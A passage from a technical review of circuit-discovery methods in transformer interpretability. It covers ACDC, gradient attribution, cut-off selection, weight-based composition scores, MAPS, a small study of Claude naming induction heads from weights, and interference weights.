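Here $m$ is an average measure of task performance, such as how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. Its value is $m(M)$ in the full model, $m(C)$ with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ with everything ablated. If these values are 4.0, 3.5 and 0.5, faithfulness is 3.0/3.5, or about 86%.

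The paper also measures completeness by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the circuit is complete, performance falls to the level of full ablation. A version of the IOI circuit without its backup heads could be faithful but not complete, because the backup heads would take over once the name-movers were ablated.

Both measures depend on what replaces the ablated activations. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's preference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) coded the same circuit as 1,041 edges, including those to and from MLPs, and replaced everything else with activations from sentences with unrelated names. This version kept 79% of the preference (3.24 of 4.11). The prompts also differed, so the ablation may not explain the whole gap. In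 early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by contrast, good scores were easier to get by patching in activations from other inputs than by mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less complete.

### Removing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which became the model for later methods. Their graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. These include the 28,512 possible connections between heads, and most of the others involve MLPs, the embeddings or the output. The algorithm works as follows:

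1. Run the model on corrupted prompts, which lack the information the task requires, and store all activations.
2. Start with the full graph and go to the output node.
3. Take one edge that enters the node, replace what it carries with the stored activation, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and the graph's.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
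5. After testing all edges into the node, move to the next node towards the input and repeat.

Once a node has no outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so the algorithm removes its incoming edges as well. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but thousands of small increases can add up, so one has to measure the final graph's divergence separately.

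The best-known result is for prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. But the version of that circuit Conmy and colleagues used for comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC found at most about a quarter of them.

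For this run, they replaced the KL divergence with a task-specific measure, the probability of numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and plotted the share of the manual circuit's edges that it found against the share of other edges that it wrongly kept. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. The area was 0.853 with the KL divergence and 0.461 with the task-specific measure, although the points were joined in a way that tends to understate it. The 68-edge graph is therefore a good result at one threshold, using a measure that did poorly over the whole range.

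ACDC can also miss one of two redundant heads. Suppose two heads supply the same information and either is enough. Removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model. Which head ACDC keeps depends only on the order in which it visits them.

### Size against accuracy

Running ACDC at several thresholds gives a curve of graph size against accuracy. Conmy and colleagues report several points on this curve for a four-layer attention-only model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The last column shows how much higher the model scores the right name than wrong ones, on average.

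| Graph | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Preference for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge graph closely matches the circuit that researchers had proposed, but both prefer a wrong name on average. The 258-edge graph does slightly better on the task than the full model, so a high task score is not enough to show that a graph behaves like the model. When Conmy and colleagues optimised the preference itself on the IOI task, they found graphs that scored over 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The KL divergence penalises such graphs because their predictions differ from the model's.

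On the IOI task, no threshold cleanly separated the heads in the known circuit from other heads. A threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all in the known circuit. A threshold of 0.00398 left 443 edges. This graph included the negative name-movers 10.7 and 11.10, which work against the right answer, but also heads that the IOI study had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

A curve of circuit size against closeness to the full model narrows the choice of threshold but doesn't determine it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared 11 thresholds and discarded any threshold for which another gave a circuit that was both smaller and closer to the full model. Moving one step up or down from the chosen threshold still changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

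### Ranking edges by estimated effect

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge. Later methods estimate all the effects together from gradients, rank the edges and keep the top $n$. If $e$ is the activation that an edge carries and $L$ is the loss, the estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

$$(e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^T \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

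Two forward passes and one backward pass give these numbers for every edge. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations. A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between them.

The plain estimate is fast but can miss important heads. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It took four seconds, but when they kept only about 6% of the edges, they lost S-inhibition heads, whose individual effects looked small. They therefore used the estimate for a lenient first cut that kept more edges, then passed those edges to a slower method that learns which ones to keep. This retained all four S-inhibition heads and took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for the slower method alone. They didn't optimise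 the first cut or test other tasks.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar weakness in larger Pythia models. At the same number of edges, a top-$n$ list based on integrated gradients recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. Scoring edges independently, whether from gradients or weights, can leave a set that doesn't connect the input to the output.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, chose $n$ by an explicit rule. They studied two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict a hidden amino acid. In their task, the hidden amino acid belongs to a segment that occurs twice, so the model can copy it from the other occurrence. They ranked heads and MLPs by estimated effect, built circuits in steps of 100 components, and then ran a binary search between the two sizes whose faithfulness fell on either side of 85%.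 In each run, they found the circuit using 500 sequences and evaluated it on another 500.

ESM-3 needed about 14% of its components for exact repeats and 17% for repeats with mutations, while ESM-C needed about 25%. The rule thus gives different circuit sizes for different models and tasks, but the 85% figure is a convention from earlier studies. In a separate analysis, the circuits for mutated repeats needed 5.20% of the edges in ESM-3 and 3.29% in ESM-C.

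"Smallest" here means the smallest graph built by adding components in ranked order. A different set might reach the same faithfulness with fewer components. Binary search also assumes that faithfulness never falls as the graph grows, but it can fall when an added component pushes the output away from the right answer. The search could then find one size at which faithfulness crosses 85% and miss a smaller one.

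### How the selection rule affects the conclusions

A cut-off can also make circuits look similar when they have little in common. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of simple proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they ranked heads by their number of connections in the extracted graph and kept the top ten. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both.

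| Examples | Ties broken by head number | Ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.666 | 0.028 |
| Near misses | 0.554 | 0.027 |

An overlap of 0.666 corresponds to sharing eight of ten heads, and 0.028 to sharing one head in about half of the comparisons. Many heads had equal counts, and breaking ties by head number put the same tied heads in both lists. Weight scores are real numbers and rarely tie, except in models whose heads share key and value weights. For those models, a top-$n$ list should come with its tie-breaking rule. Sheng and Fu also recommend reporting the threshold, a random baseline, and whether the graph treats queries and keys separately.

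Even with a fixed rule, the prompts affect which edges survive. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying from a repeated sequence, using words of different frequency. In the largest model, the average overlap between two circuits was only 0.385 when their words came from the same frequency band and 0.366 when they came from different bands. Yet circuits from one sample of prompts worked about equally well on another sample from the same band. ACDC may therefore remove an edge only because the model has a substitute for it. In all but the smallest model, the edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five frequency conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

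A ranking made from weights would avoid part of this problem because its order does not depend on prompts. Two samples could give different values of $n$, but the smaller graph would always be part of the larger one.

A common shortcut in testing a circuit is to keep all outgoing edges of any head or MLP that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the same study, this raised accuracy for the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges. For example, a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 216 possible edges to later heads. If only one of them passes the cut-off but the test keeps all 216, a good result is no evidence for the cut-off.

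### Applying the rule to weight scores

For GPT-2 small, one could rank all 28,512 edges between heads by Projection Kernel or another score, keep the top $n$, and patch the rest with activations from corrupted prompts. The ranking doesn't cover MLPs, embeddings or the output, so their connections would stay intact, and heads could still influence each other through the MLPs. To avoid counting this influence toward the graph's faithfulness, $m(\varnothing)$ should be the performance with all 28,512 edges patched. Binary search would then take about 15 evaluations to find a value of $n$ that reaches 85% faithfulness.

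That graph could be large, because it has to include the lowest-ranked edge essential to the task and every edge ranked above it, including unrelated ones. For example, the IOI circuit's value connections into the S-inhibition heads fall outside the top 20 value edges by Projection Kernel. If an essential edge ranked 3,000th overall, the graph would need 3,000 edges for a task whose main chain has 48.

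It may work better to make a loose first cut using the weights, as Gu and colleagues did with gradients, and then prune with ACDC. Starting from 3,000 edges between heads would leave almost 90% fewer such edges to test, but no later step could restore an edge lost in the first cut.

A comparison with random graphs would show whether the weight ranking contributes anything. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) similarly ablates groups of heads that tend to be active together and compares the damage from each group with the damage from five matched sets of random heads. Five is few, because a group no better than its controls would still do the most damage about one time in six. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used 100 random graphs per circuit.

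Elhage et al., Merullo et al., and Yamagiwa et al. did not set their thresholds this way. The behavioural studies above ranked components by their effects on a task, so their results don't show how many edges ranked by weights would be needed to reach 85%.

Choosing the cut-off from behaviour also loses much of the advantage of working from weights. Setting it with IOI prompts requires a dataset, a corrupted version of that dataset and a performance measure, and the resulting graph's size is justified only for that task. Pruning makes the graph even more specific to the task, because it would remove an edge that matters only for completing code.

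### Tuning and testing on the same circuit

Suppose a researcher tries three scores, with and without folding layer normalisation into the weights, at ten cut-offs each, and reports whichever of the 60 settings best reproduces the IOI circuit. This is circular because the researcher used the known circuit both to choose the setting and to evaluate it. The match partly reflects that choice and overstates how well the method would do elsewhere.

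Choosing the threshold by faithfulness on IOI prompts is less circular, since it doesn't use the list of known heads. The chosen graph's ability to perform the IOI task still wouldn't be a discovery, because the graph was selected for that ability. Recovering the known heads would be a real result, but a weaker one than it seems, because Wang and colleagues found those heads through interventions on the same task.

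Testing a cut-off on held-out prompts, such as the second 500 sequences that Pomerants and colleagues used, guards against overfitting to one sample of prompts, but it does not show that the cut-off works for another circuit. Showing that requires choosing the score, preprocessing and cut-off on the IOI circuit, then applying them unchanged to a circuit that played no part in the choice. The greater-than circuit in the same model is a candidate, though it relies heavily on MLPs. The induction circuit is a poor choice because the IOI circuit already includes induction heads and previous-token heads.

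Applying the cut-off to a second model is a harder test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) calibrated a cut-off for induction heads on Pythia 410M, keeping heads that scored at least 50 on a measure of selectivity for induction. In Pythia 1B, the same cut-off kept only three of the circuit's six heads, and the right cut-off was 30. If a researcher adjusts a cut-off after it fails on a held-out circuit, that circuit becomes part of the calibration, and the next test needs a new one.

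## Building a circuit from the edges that remain

A cut-off leaves a list of edges, each with an earlier head, a later head and a type. Nothing in the list shows which edges work together or what they do. The full procedure for getting from the weights to a candidate circuit is:

1. Fold the layer normalisation gains into the query, key and value weights, and centre the output weights.
2. Score every pair of heads in different layers for query, key and value connections. GPT-2 small has 28,512 of these scores.
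3. Apply the cut-off, and keep the type of each edge that passes.
4. Drop every head that has no edges left.
5. Follow the remaining edges from earlier layers to later ones and list the paths.
6. Propose a function for each head on a path, then test the proposal by running the model.

Step 4 should remove only heads with no edges. A head with only outgoing edges may read the token embeddings directly, and a head with only incoming edges may write to the output, as the name-mover heads do.

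### Following a path

An edge's type determines how a path can continue, because only a value edge passes on what the earlier head wrote. In the IOI circuit, none of the edges leading from previous-token head 4.11 to name-mover head 9.9 carry the name "Mary". They only affect where head 9.9 attends, and head 9.9 then copies the name.

Two strong edges in a row don't guarantee a working path. Suppose head $b$ has two components of equal strength, one that reads direction 1 and writes direction 3, and another that reads direction 2 and writes direction 4. Head $a$ writes only direction 1, and head $c$ reads only direction 4. Both edges have a Composition Score of 0.71, but nothing that $a$ writes can reach $c$ through the values of $b$. The product of all three heads' matrices is zero, which reveals the problem. If $c$ reads through its keys, this product is

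$$W_{QK}^c W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a = (W_Q^c)^T \, (W_K^c W_O^b)(W_V^b W_O^a) \, W_V^a$$

Both matrices in brackets are 64 × 64, and scoring the two edges has already produced them, so checking a path takes little more computation than scoring another edge.

A path through a head can also join edges that serve different functions of that head. Yamagiwa and colleagues label head 10.7 as a negative name-mover, but it also has the tenth-highest induction score in GPT-2 small, so an edge into it may serve one function and an edge out of it the other.

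### Tracing from a known component

The procedure can start from a part of the model whose role is already known and look only at its neighbours. Merullo and colleagues started from component 7.9.6, which belongs to an S-inhibition head. They scored earlier heads against the direction this component reads and later heads against the direction it writes.

A component is a good starting point because it has only one direction in and one direction out. For a component $\tau u v^T$, an earlier head $a$ that feeds its values and a later head with matrix $M^c$, the product along the path splits into separate factors:

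$$\|M^c \, \tau u v^T \, W_{OV}^a\|_F = \tau \, \|M^c u\| \, \|(W_{OV}^a)^T v\|$$

So if both edges are strong, the path works, and the mismatch in the example above cannot occur. But the path's strength also includes $\tau$, which the component scores leave out, so a path through a very weak component can still carry very little.

Heads from the IOI circuit stood out more clearly on both sides than in the noisy scores for the whole of head 7.9. Merullo and colleagues describe the result as "almost the full IOI circuit" in one place and "a large chunk" of it in another. They judged it by eye from a plot with the known heads circled, and they don't give a cut-off or count the unrelated heads that scored as high.

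The starting point came from earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to show that 7.9 is an S-inhibition head. Merullo and colleagues singled out its component 6 by scoring the head against 9.9, a partner they knew from the same study. They acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on earlier findings about GPT-2 small. Without those findings, they would have had 9,216 components to choose from.

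Tracing one step in each direction from head 7.9 also can't reach the whole circuit. The previous-token heads are two steps back, behind the induction heads. The trace would have to follow a key connection to reach them, and the only one examined had no outlying component. One step also misses the other three S-inhibition heads, which work alongside 7.9 and so are not its neighbours in the circuit.

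### Component 8.3.0 and head 9.9

Head 9.9 copies whatever it attends to, so Merullo and colleagues reasoned that heads outside the IOI circuit probably also influence where it attends. They then looked for such heads using the same scores for components feeding 9.9's queries, where 8.3.0 ranked first. Components 6.1.1, 6.2.5 and 6.7.3 also stood out, and nobody had linked any of these four heads to copying.

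The researchers could not tell from the weights what these heads do, so they ran the model on web documents and collected the places where each head put at least half of its attention on one token. Head 6.2 spread its attention too widely for this method to help. Heads 6.1 and 6.7 behaved somewhat like S-inhibition heads, but with less preference for earlier items in a list. Head 8.3 often attended to a word that could plausibly come next. For example, in the phrase "to give him some money and to allow", from a sentence about negotiating with David, it attended from "allow" back to "him".

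They ruled out two familiar roles for head 8.3. A copying head should write the token it attends to, so they converted each head's output into a ranking of tokens and checked whether the attended token came first. It did so 100% of the time for head 9.9 and 0% of the time for head 8.3. The S-inhibition heads also score 0% on this test, but 8.3 doesn't behave like them on IOI sentences. Removing component 8.3.0 barely changed 9.9's preference between the names. Moving 8.3's output along that component's line did affect the preference, but did not select a name by position the way the S-inhibition components do. Head 8.3 could still act as an S-inhibition head on other kinds of text.

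A test of whether head 8.3 attends to relevant continuations used 84 pairs of short texts built from nine verbs and their typical objects. For example, "pork" is a likely continuation of "I see the pork. I am eating", but not if "eating" is replaced with "drinking". Head 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. This is good evidence about where 8.3 attends, but it isn't evidence about the edge to 9.9, because a head's attention depends on its query and key weights, while the edge depends on what the head writes.

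Only one experiment tested the edge on ordinary text. In documents where 8.3 was highly active, the researchers added the direction that 8.3.0 writes, multiplied by −1,000, to the residual stream. If 9.9 uses 8.3.0's output to select what to copy, it should then attend more to the token that 8.3 attends to. Its average attention to that token rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied between examples. Phrases of several tokens explain some of the variation. To copy "the corridor", for example, 9.9 would have to attend to "the" first, but 8.3 attends to "corridor".

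The connection is therefore plausible, but its function is unproven. Adding a large vector shows that 9.9 can respond to this direction, which the score already suggested. Removing 8.3.0 on text where it is active would show whether 9.9 normally depends on it, but Merullo and colleagues report a removal only for the IOI task. Scoring the weights narrowed the search to four heads, but all the evidence about what those heads do came from running the model.

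### Hubs in the whole graph

The procedure can also start without a known component, by drawing every edge that passes the cut-off. In the diagram that Yamagiwa and colleagues drew with 20 edges per type, head 4.7 stood out. It had high key scores with many later heads and high value scores with many earlier ones.

Heads like this are hubs, and Yamagiwa and colleagues define two scores to find them. The inlet score measures the extent to which a head receives the highest kernels from earlier heads. The outlet score measures the extent to which it sends the highest kernels to later heads. Each type of connection has its own pair of scores. Head 4.7 has the highest inlet score for values and the highest outlet score for keys.

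A head with this pattern, which reads what many earlier heads write and writes where many later heads read, could be a relay that attends to its own position and passes the contents on. To check, Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and measured how much each head attended to its own position. Head 4.7 averaged 36%, compared with about 3% for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions. They therefore call 4.7 an identity head, the existing name for heads with this attention pattern.

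The identity-head label fits head 4.7 less well than it fits heads 0.3, 0.1 and 1.11. Those three put at least 90% of their attention on the current position, while 4.7 puts most of its attention on other positions in these sequences. Head 4.7 is unusual mainly for its location, since the other strong identity heads are in the first two layers. BLOOM-560M also has identity heads with high inlet and outlet scores, so the link between identity heads and hubs is not limited to one model.

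Hubs create misleading paths because every incoming edge combines with every outgoing one. A hub with 8 incoming value edges and 12 outgoing edges adds 96 two-step paths to the graph, so each of the 8 earlier heads appears to feed each of the 12 later heads. Many of these paths may carry no information, because the hub has 64 directions and its connections to different heads can use different ones. Multiplying the matrices of the three heads on a path can identify the paths that don't work.

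The product also doesn't measure how much a relay adds to the direct connection between an earlier head and a later one. When head 4.7 attends to its own position, it reads a vector that later heads can also read directly, since the residual stream keeps everything written to it. The path through 4.7 may therefore add little. It would matter if 4.7 amplified the information or rotated it into directions that the later head reads better. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the contribution of 4.7 from what the residual stream carries anyway. One way to do so would be to ablate 4.7 and measure the change in the later heads' attention.

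Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to list the paths through a hub separately than to delete the hub.

### Which tokens a head can write

A path of numbered heads explains little until one knows what each head does. One way to find out without running the model is to compare a head's weights with the vocabulary. The model's final matrix holds a vector $e_t$ for every token, and the more the last residual stream vector points along $e_t$, the more likely the model is to predict that token. Yamagiwa and colleagues project these vectors onto the subspace a head writes to and rank the tokens by

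$$\left\| P \, \frac{e_t - \bar{e}}{\|e_t - \bar{e}\|} \right\|$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average token vector and $P$ projects onto the head's subspace, after they have applied the final layer normalisation to the weights. The value is 1 if the subspace contains the token's whole direction and 0 if it contains none of it. A random direction would score about 0.29 in GPT-2 small. Dividing by the length matters because rare tokens tend to have long vectors, and without the division those tokens would dominate the lists.

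The ten highest-ranked tokens for a head in the middle or late layers often have a clear theme. For head 9.4 they are personal pronouns, for 8.5 they are punctuation marks such as "?" and "!", and for 10.6 many are about politics. The lists for heads in early layers are harder to interpret.

Even a clear list of top tokens isn't enough to tell what a head does. The top tokens of induction heads are often numbers, although these heads can copy any kind of token. The formula also discards sign, so a head that suppresses political words could have the same list as one that promotes them. To find out what head 10.6 and others do, Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged the tokens each head promotes over a large body of web text. They found no meaningful pattern, since most of the text was unrelated to each head's top tokens.

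### Testing heads for known relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use both ends of the OV matrix, so they can also ask which input leads to which output. Their method, MAPS, gives every pair of tokens a score

$$m(s, t) = u_t^T \, W_{OV} \, e_s$$

where $e_s$ is now the embedding of the source token $s$ and $u_t$ is the output vector of the target token $t$. A high score means that the head promotes $t$ when it attends to $s$. In all but one of their models, they first pass the embeddings through the first MLP, which brings them closer to what later heads read.

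To test a head for a relation such as country to capital, they take a list $D$ of known pairs, such as France and Paris, and calculate the share for which the target is among the head's $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, t \in \mathrm{top}_k(s) \,\right]$$

For GPT-2, $k$ is 1 for copying and 10 for most other relations. Reversing the signs of the scores tests whether a head suppresses the target instead. Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 relations in six models and counted a head as implementing a relation if $\phi$ reached 15%. GPT-2's list has 43 countries, so a head needs only 7 correct capitals to pass.

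They checked this cut-off on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real OV matrices in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1,200 heads, 5 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models. If the random matrices are a fair baseline, about 2% of the heads found in GPT-2 XL are false positives.

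A random ranking of GPT-2's tokens would put a given target in the top ten for only about one in 5,000 pairs. Some random matrices still passed, probably because related words have similar vectors. If a random matrix happens to send one country towards the group of capitals, it will probably send other countries there too.

The check has the same weakness as the random nulls for edges. A matrix of independent random numbers has full rank, whereas an OV matrix in GPT-2 XL has a rank of at most 64. The random matrix also doesn't favour the parts of the residual stream that trained heads share. The check can't measure how often a simple copying head is mistaken for a head with a different function, either. "Big" and "bigger" probably have similar vectors, so a head that copies "big" might also rank "bigger" in its top ten and be counted as a head that forms comparatives.

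Tests on running models support many of the labels. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for most relations correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with the heads' outputs when they attended only to the source word. In Pythia 12B, removing the highest-scoring country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads left it at 95%. The experiment could remove up to 150 heads, so it shows that the heads matter as a group but does not confirm each label.

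Elhelo and Geva also had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe heads without a prepared list of relations. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix enlarged most and gave GPT-4o the five highest-scoring targets for each. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present.

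In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified the name-movers and negative name-movers of the IOI circuit as heads that copy or suppress names. It also found 25 other heads that do something similar. These may be false positives, or they may serve tasks that nobody has studied.

MAPS is less suited to the rest of the circuit. It ignores the QK matrix, so it can't distinguish a name-mover from an induction head if both copy the same tokens. S-inhibition heads pass on the position of a name, which a pair of tokens can't represent. The edges can supply some of the missing information. For example, a copying head with a strong key connection from a previous-token head is a candidate induction head, though neither the copying nor the edge is enough evidence on its own.

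### Claude reading a network's weights

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had a language model do this kind of reasoning. The study repeats experiments in which Takehi and colleagues gave the weights of small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They reported that Astra listed exactly the right copying heads in all three language models they tried, but they made only two attempts per model and stated no grading rules. Kundu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, trained new networks and fixed the grading rules before the first run.

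The three networks predict text one character at a time. Each has four layers of six heads, with about 7.1 million weights in those layers. One was trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters (romaji) and one on English. Kundu removed the embeddings, the final layer normalisation and the output matrix. Without them, nothing linked the weights to particular characters, so MAPS could not have been used. Claude had to name the training language, the induction heads and the previous-token heads. It could analyse the remaining matrices in a Python session with up to 40 tool calls, but it was not allowed to run any layer on any input, even a random one. There were five runs per network.

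To find the correct answers, Kundu ran the complete networks on random characters repeated twice and measured where each head attended. A head counted as a correct answer if it gave at least 30% of its attention to the relevant position. The table compares these heads with Claude's most common answers.

| Training text | Measured induction head | Named by Claude | Measured previous-token heads | Named by Claude |
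|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 | 0.3, 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Romaji | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| English | 3.3 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude included the measured induction head in all 15 runs. This is less impressive for Python, where Claude named four of the six heads in the last layer, because four heads chosen at random from that layer would include the right one two times out of three. In every run, each head Claude named also had a higher measured induction score than each head it left out, which is stronger evidence. For Claude's most common answer on each network, guessing the same number of heads at random from the last layer would achieve this on all three networks about once in 1,800 tries.

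Claude's main error with induction heads was therefore where it cut off its list. The extra heads it named came next in the ranking, but their measured scores were between 0.03 and 0.19, well below the required 0.3. Including them lowered the average F1 score to 0.70. F1 combines the share of named heads that are correct with the share of correct heads that are named.

The errors on previous-token heads had a different cause. Without the position embeddings, the weights showed how the heads' offsets differed but not which head attended exactly one position back, so Claude had to guess. Its answers were right in nine of the ten runs on romaji and English, but it never found head 2.0, the strongest previous-token head in the Python network, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. Two of the five Python runs also missed head 0.3 and named 0.4 and 0.5 instead.

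Claude misidentified the training language as English in all 15 runs. It had found a useful clue when it estimated that the Python network used about 75 to 100 independent character directions, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two networks. But it explained this difference away and never considered romaji.

The prompt did not suggest a method, but in every run Claude formed the QK and OV products and calculated composition scores against random matrices, often folding in the layer normalisation gains. It used the term "K-composition" every time, so it was evidently applying the published method of Elhage and colleagues. Kundu checked the transcripts for rule-breaking and found 24 suspicious calculations, but all were random baselines.

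The test is small. Each network has only one induction head above the threshold, and five runs on the same weights with the same method are not five independent tests. In other experiments, Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, but none of them was a language model, so it is unclear whether Claude would also have named induction heads in a transformer that had none. The correct answers also come from attention patterns alone, so they don't show that the networks needed the heads to continue a repeated sequence.

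## What weight scores leave out

A graph of connections between heads can mislead even if every score is correct and the cut-off is sensible. The formulas cover only the direct path through the residual stream and don't account for the text the model reads. They also assume that a head is the right unit. Several methods fill these gaps, usually by running the model, but each still needs its own cut-off.

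### Feed-forward layers and normalisation

In GPT-2 small, six MLPs sit between a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 9. The earlier head's output can pass through or skip each MLP, which gives $2^6 = 64$ routes even if we ignore the other heads. The Composition Score and the Projection Kernel measure only the route that skips all six.

No fixed matrix product covers the other 63, because an MLP is not linear. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies an activation function to each of 3,072 neurons, and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{out}}$. For a small change in the earlier head's output, a key connection through one MLP behaves like

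$$W_{QK}^r \, W_{\text{out}} \, D \, W_{\text{in}} \, W_{OV}^w$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each neuron's activation function. A neuron that is firmly off has a slope near zero, so nothing passes through it. The slopes change from token to token, and the route has a definite strength only for a given input. Averaging $D$ over a large body of text would give a single matrix, but it might describe a route that no actual sentence uses.

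Normalisation also depends on the input, because folding the gains into the weights still leaves the division by the standard deviation $s$ at each position. On the query side, $s$ scales all of a head's attention scores together, which makes its attention sharper or flatter. On the key side, it scales each position separately, so the same output from an earlier head has less effect on the score where the rest of the residual stream is large.

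The earlier head also affects $s$. Suppose its output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and makes up 36% of the stream's squared length. Removing the head shrinks $s$ by a fifth, making everything else the later head reads 25% larger. Methods that run the model can use the measured value of $s$, but most treat it as a constant and miss this effect.

### Position encoding and shared keys

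In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix is the same at every distance between tokens. Rotary position embeddings instead rotate pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. If the query and key are $\tau$ tokens apart, the QK matrix becomes

$$W_{QK,\tau} = W_Q^T R_\tau W_K$$

where $R_\tau$ rotates each pair of entries at its own speed. Consider a single pair that turns by 60° per token. If a query and a key of length 1 point the same way at offset 0, their dot product is 1. It falls to 0.5 at offset 1 and to −1 at offset 3. The same two directions can therefore attract attention at one distance and repel it at another.

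The thin version of the Composition Score still works at a fixed offset. With $M = W_K^r W_O^w$ as before, the squared numerator for a key connection is

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(M^T R_\tau^T \, G_Q \, R_\tau M \, G_V\right)$$

Each edge now has a score for every offset, so one has to choose the largest score, the average or the score at a particular distance before applying a cut-off. The Projection Kernel avoids this choice by ignoring the rotation, but it can't distinguish an edge that works only between neighbouring tokens from one that works at any distance.

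Heads that share key and value weights also get identical Projection Kernel scores for their key and value connections. In Qwen2-0.5B, seven heads share each set of weights, so a list of the top 20 key connections would contain only three distinct scores.

These ties are accurate because the seven heads compute the same keys, so it makes sense to give each shared set of keys one place in the ranking. The original Composition Score avoids ties because it multiplies the shared keys by each head's own query weights. But the seven key scores then differ only because of those query weights, and the earlier head's output doesn't pass through them. To find out which of the seven heads uses the information, we need their actual queries, which means running the model.

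### Interference weights

A large product shows that the later head would respond if the earlier head wrote in a certain direction. It doesn't show that any text makes the earlier head write in that direction when the later head could use it. The residual stream also has too few dimensions for training to set every connection separately, so training can leave large connections that serve no purpose. For example, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million possible connections from a current token to a next token. If they all pass through a stream of width 256, they form a matrix with rank at most 256, and strengthening a useful connection changes many others.

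In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call connections of this kind interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with these dimensions, trained on English text and code. The model has no normalisation, so every linear path is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer that learns to reproduce the MLP's output using features that are mostly inactive. Multiplying out the paths between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit weights.

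They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, which they estimate from the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a weight $w$ that feeds the score of token $j$ directly, the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \, w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[ z^2 \, p_j (1 - p_j) \right]$$

where $z$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

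Because of the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$, a weight's size is a poor guide to its effectiveness. With a source activity of 1, a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 10% has an effectiveness of 0.045. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of 0.000045, a thousand times less.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Every time this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

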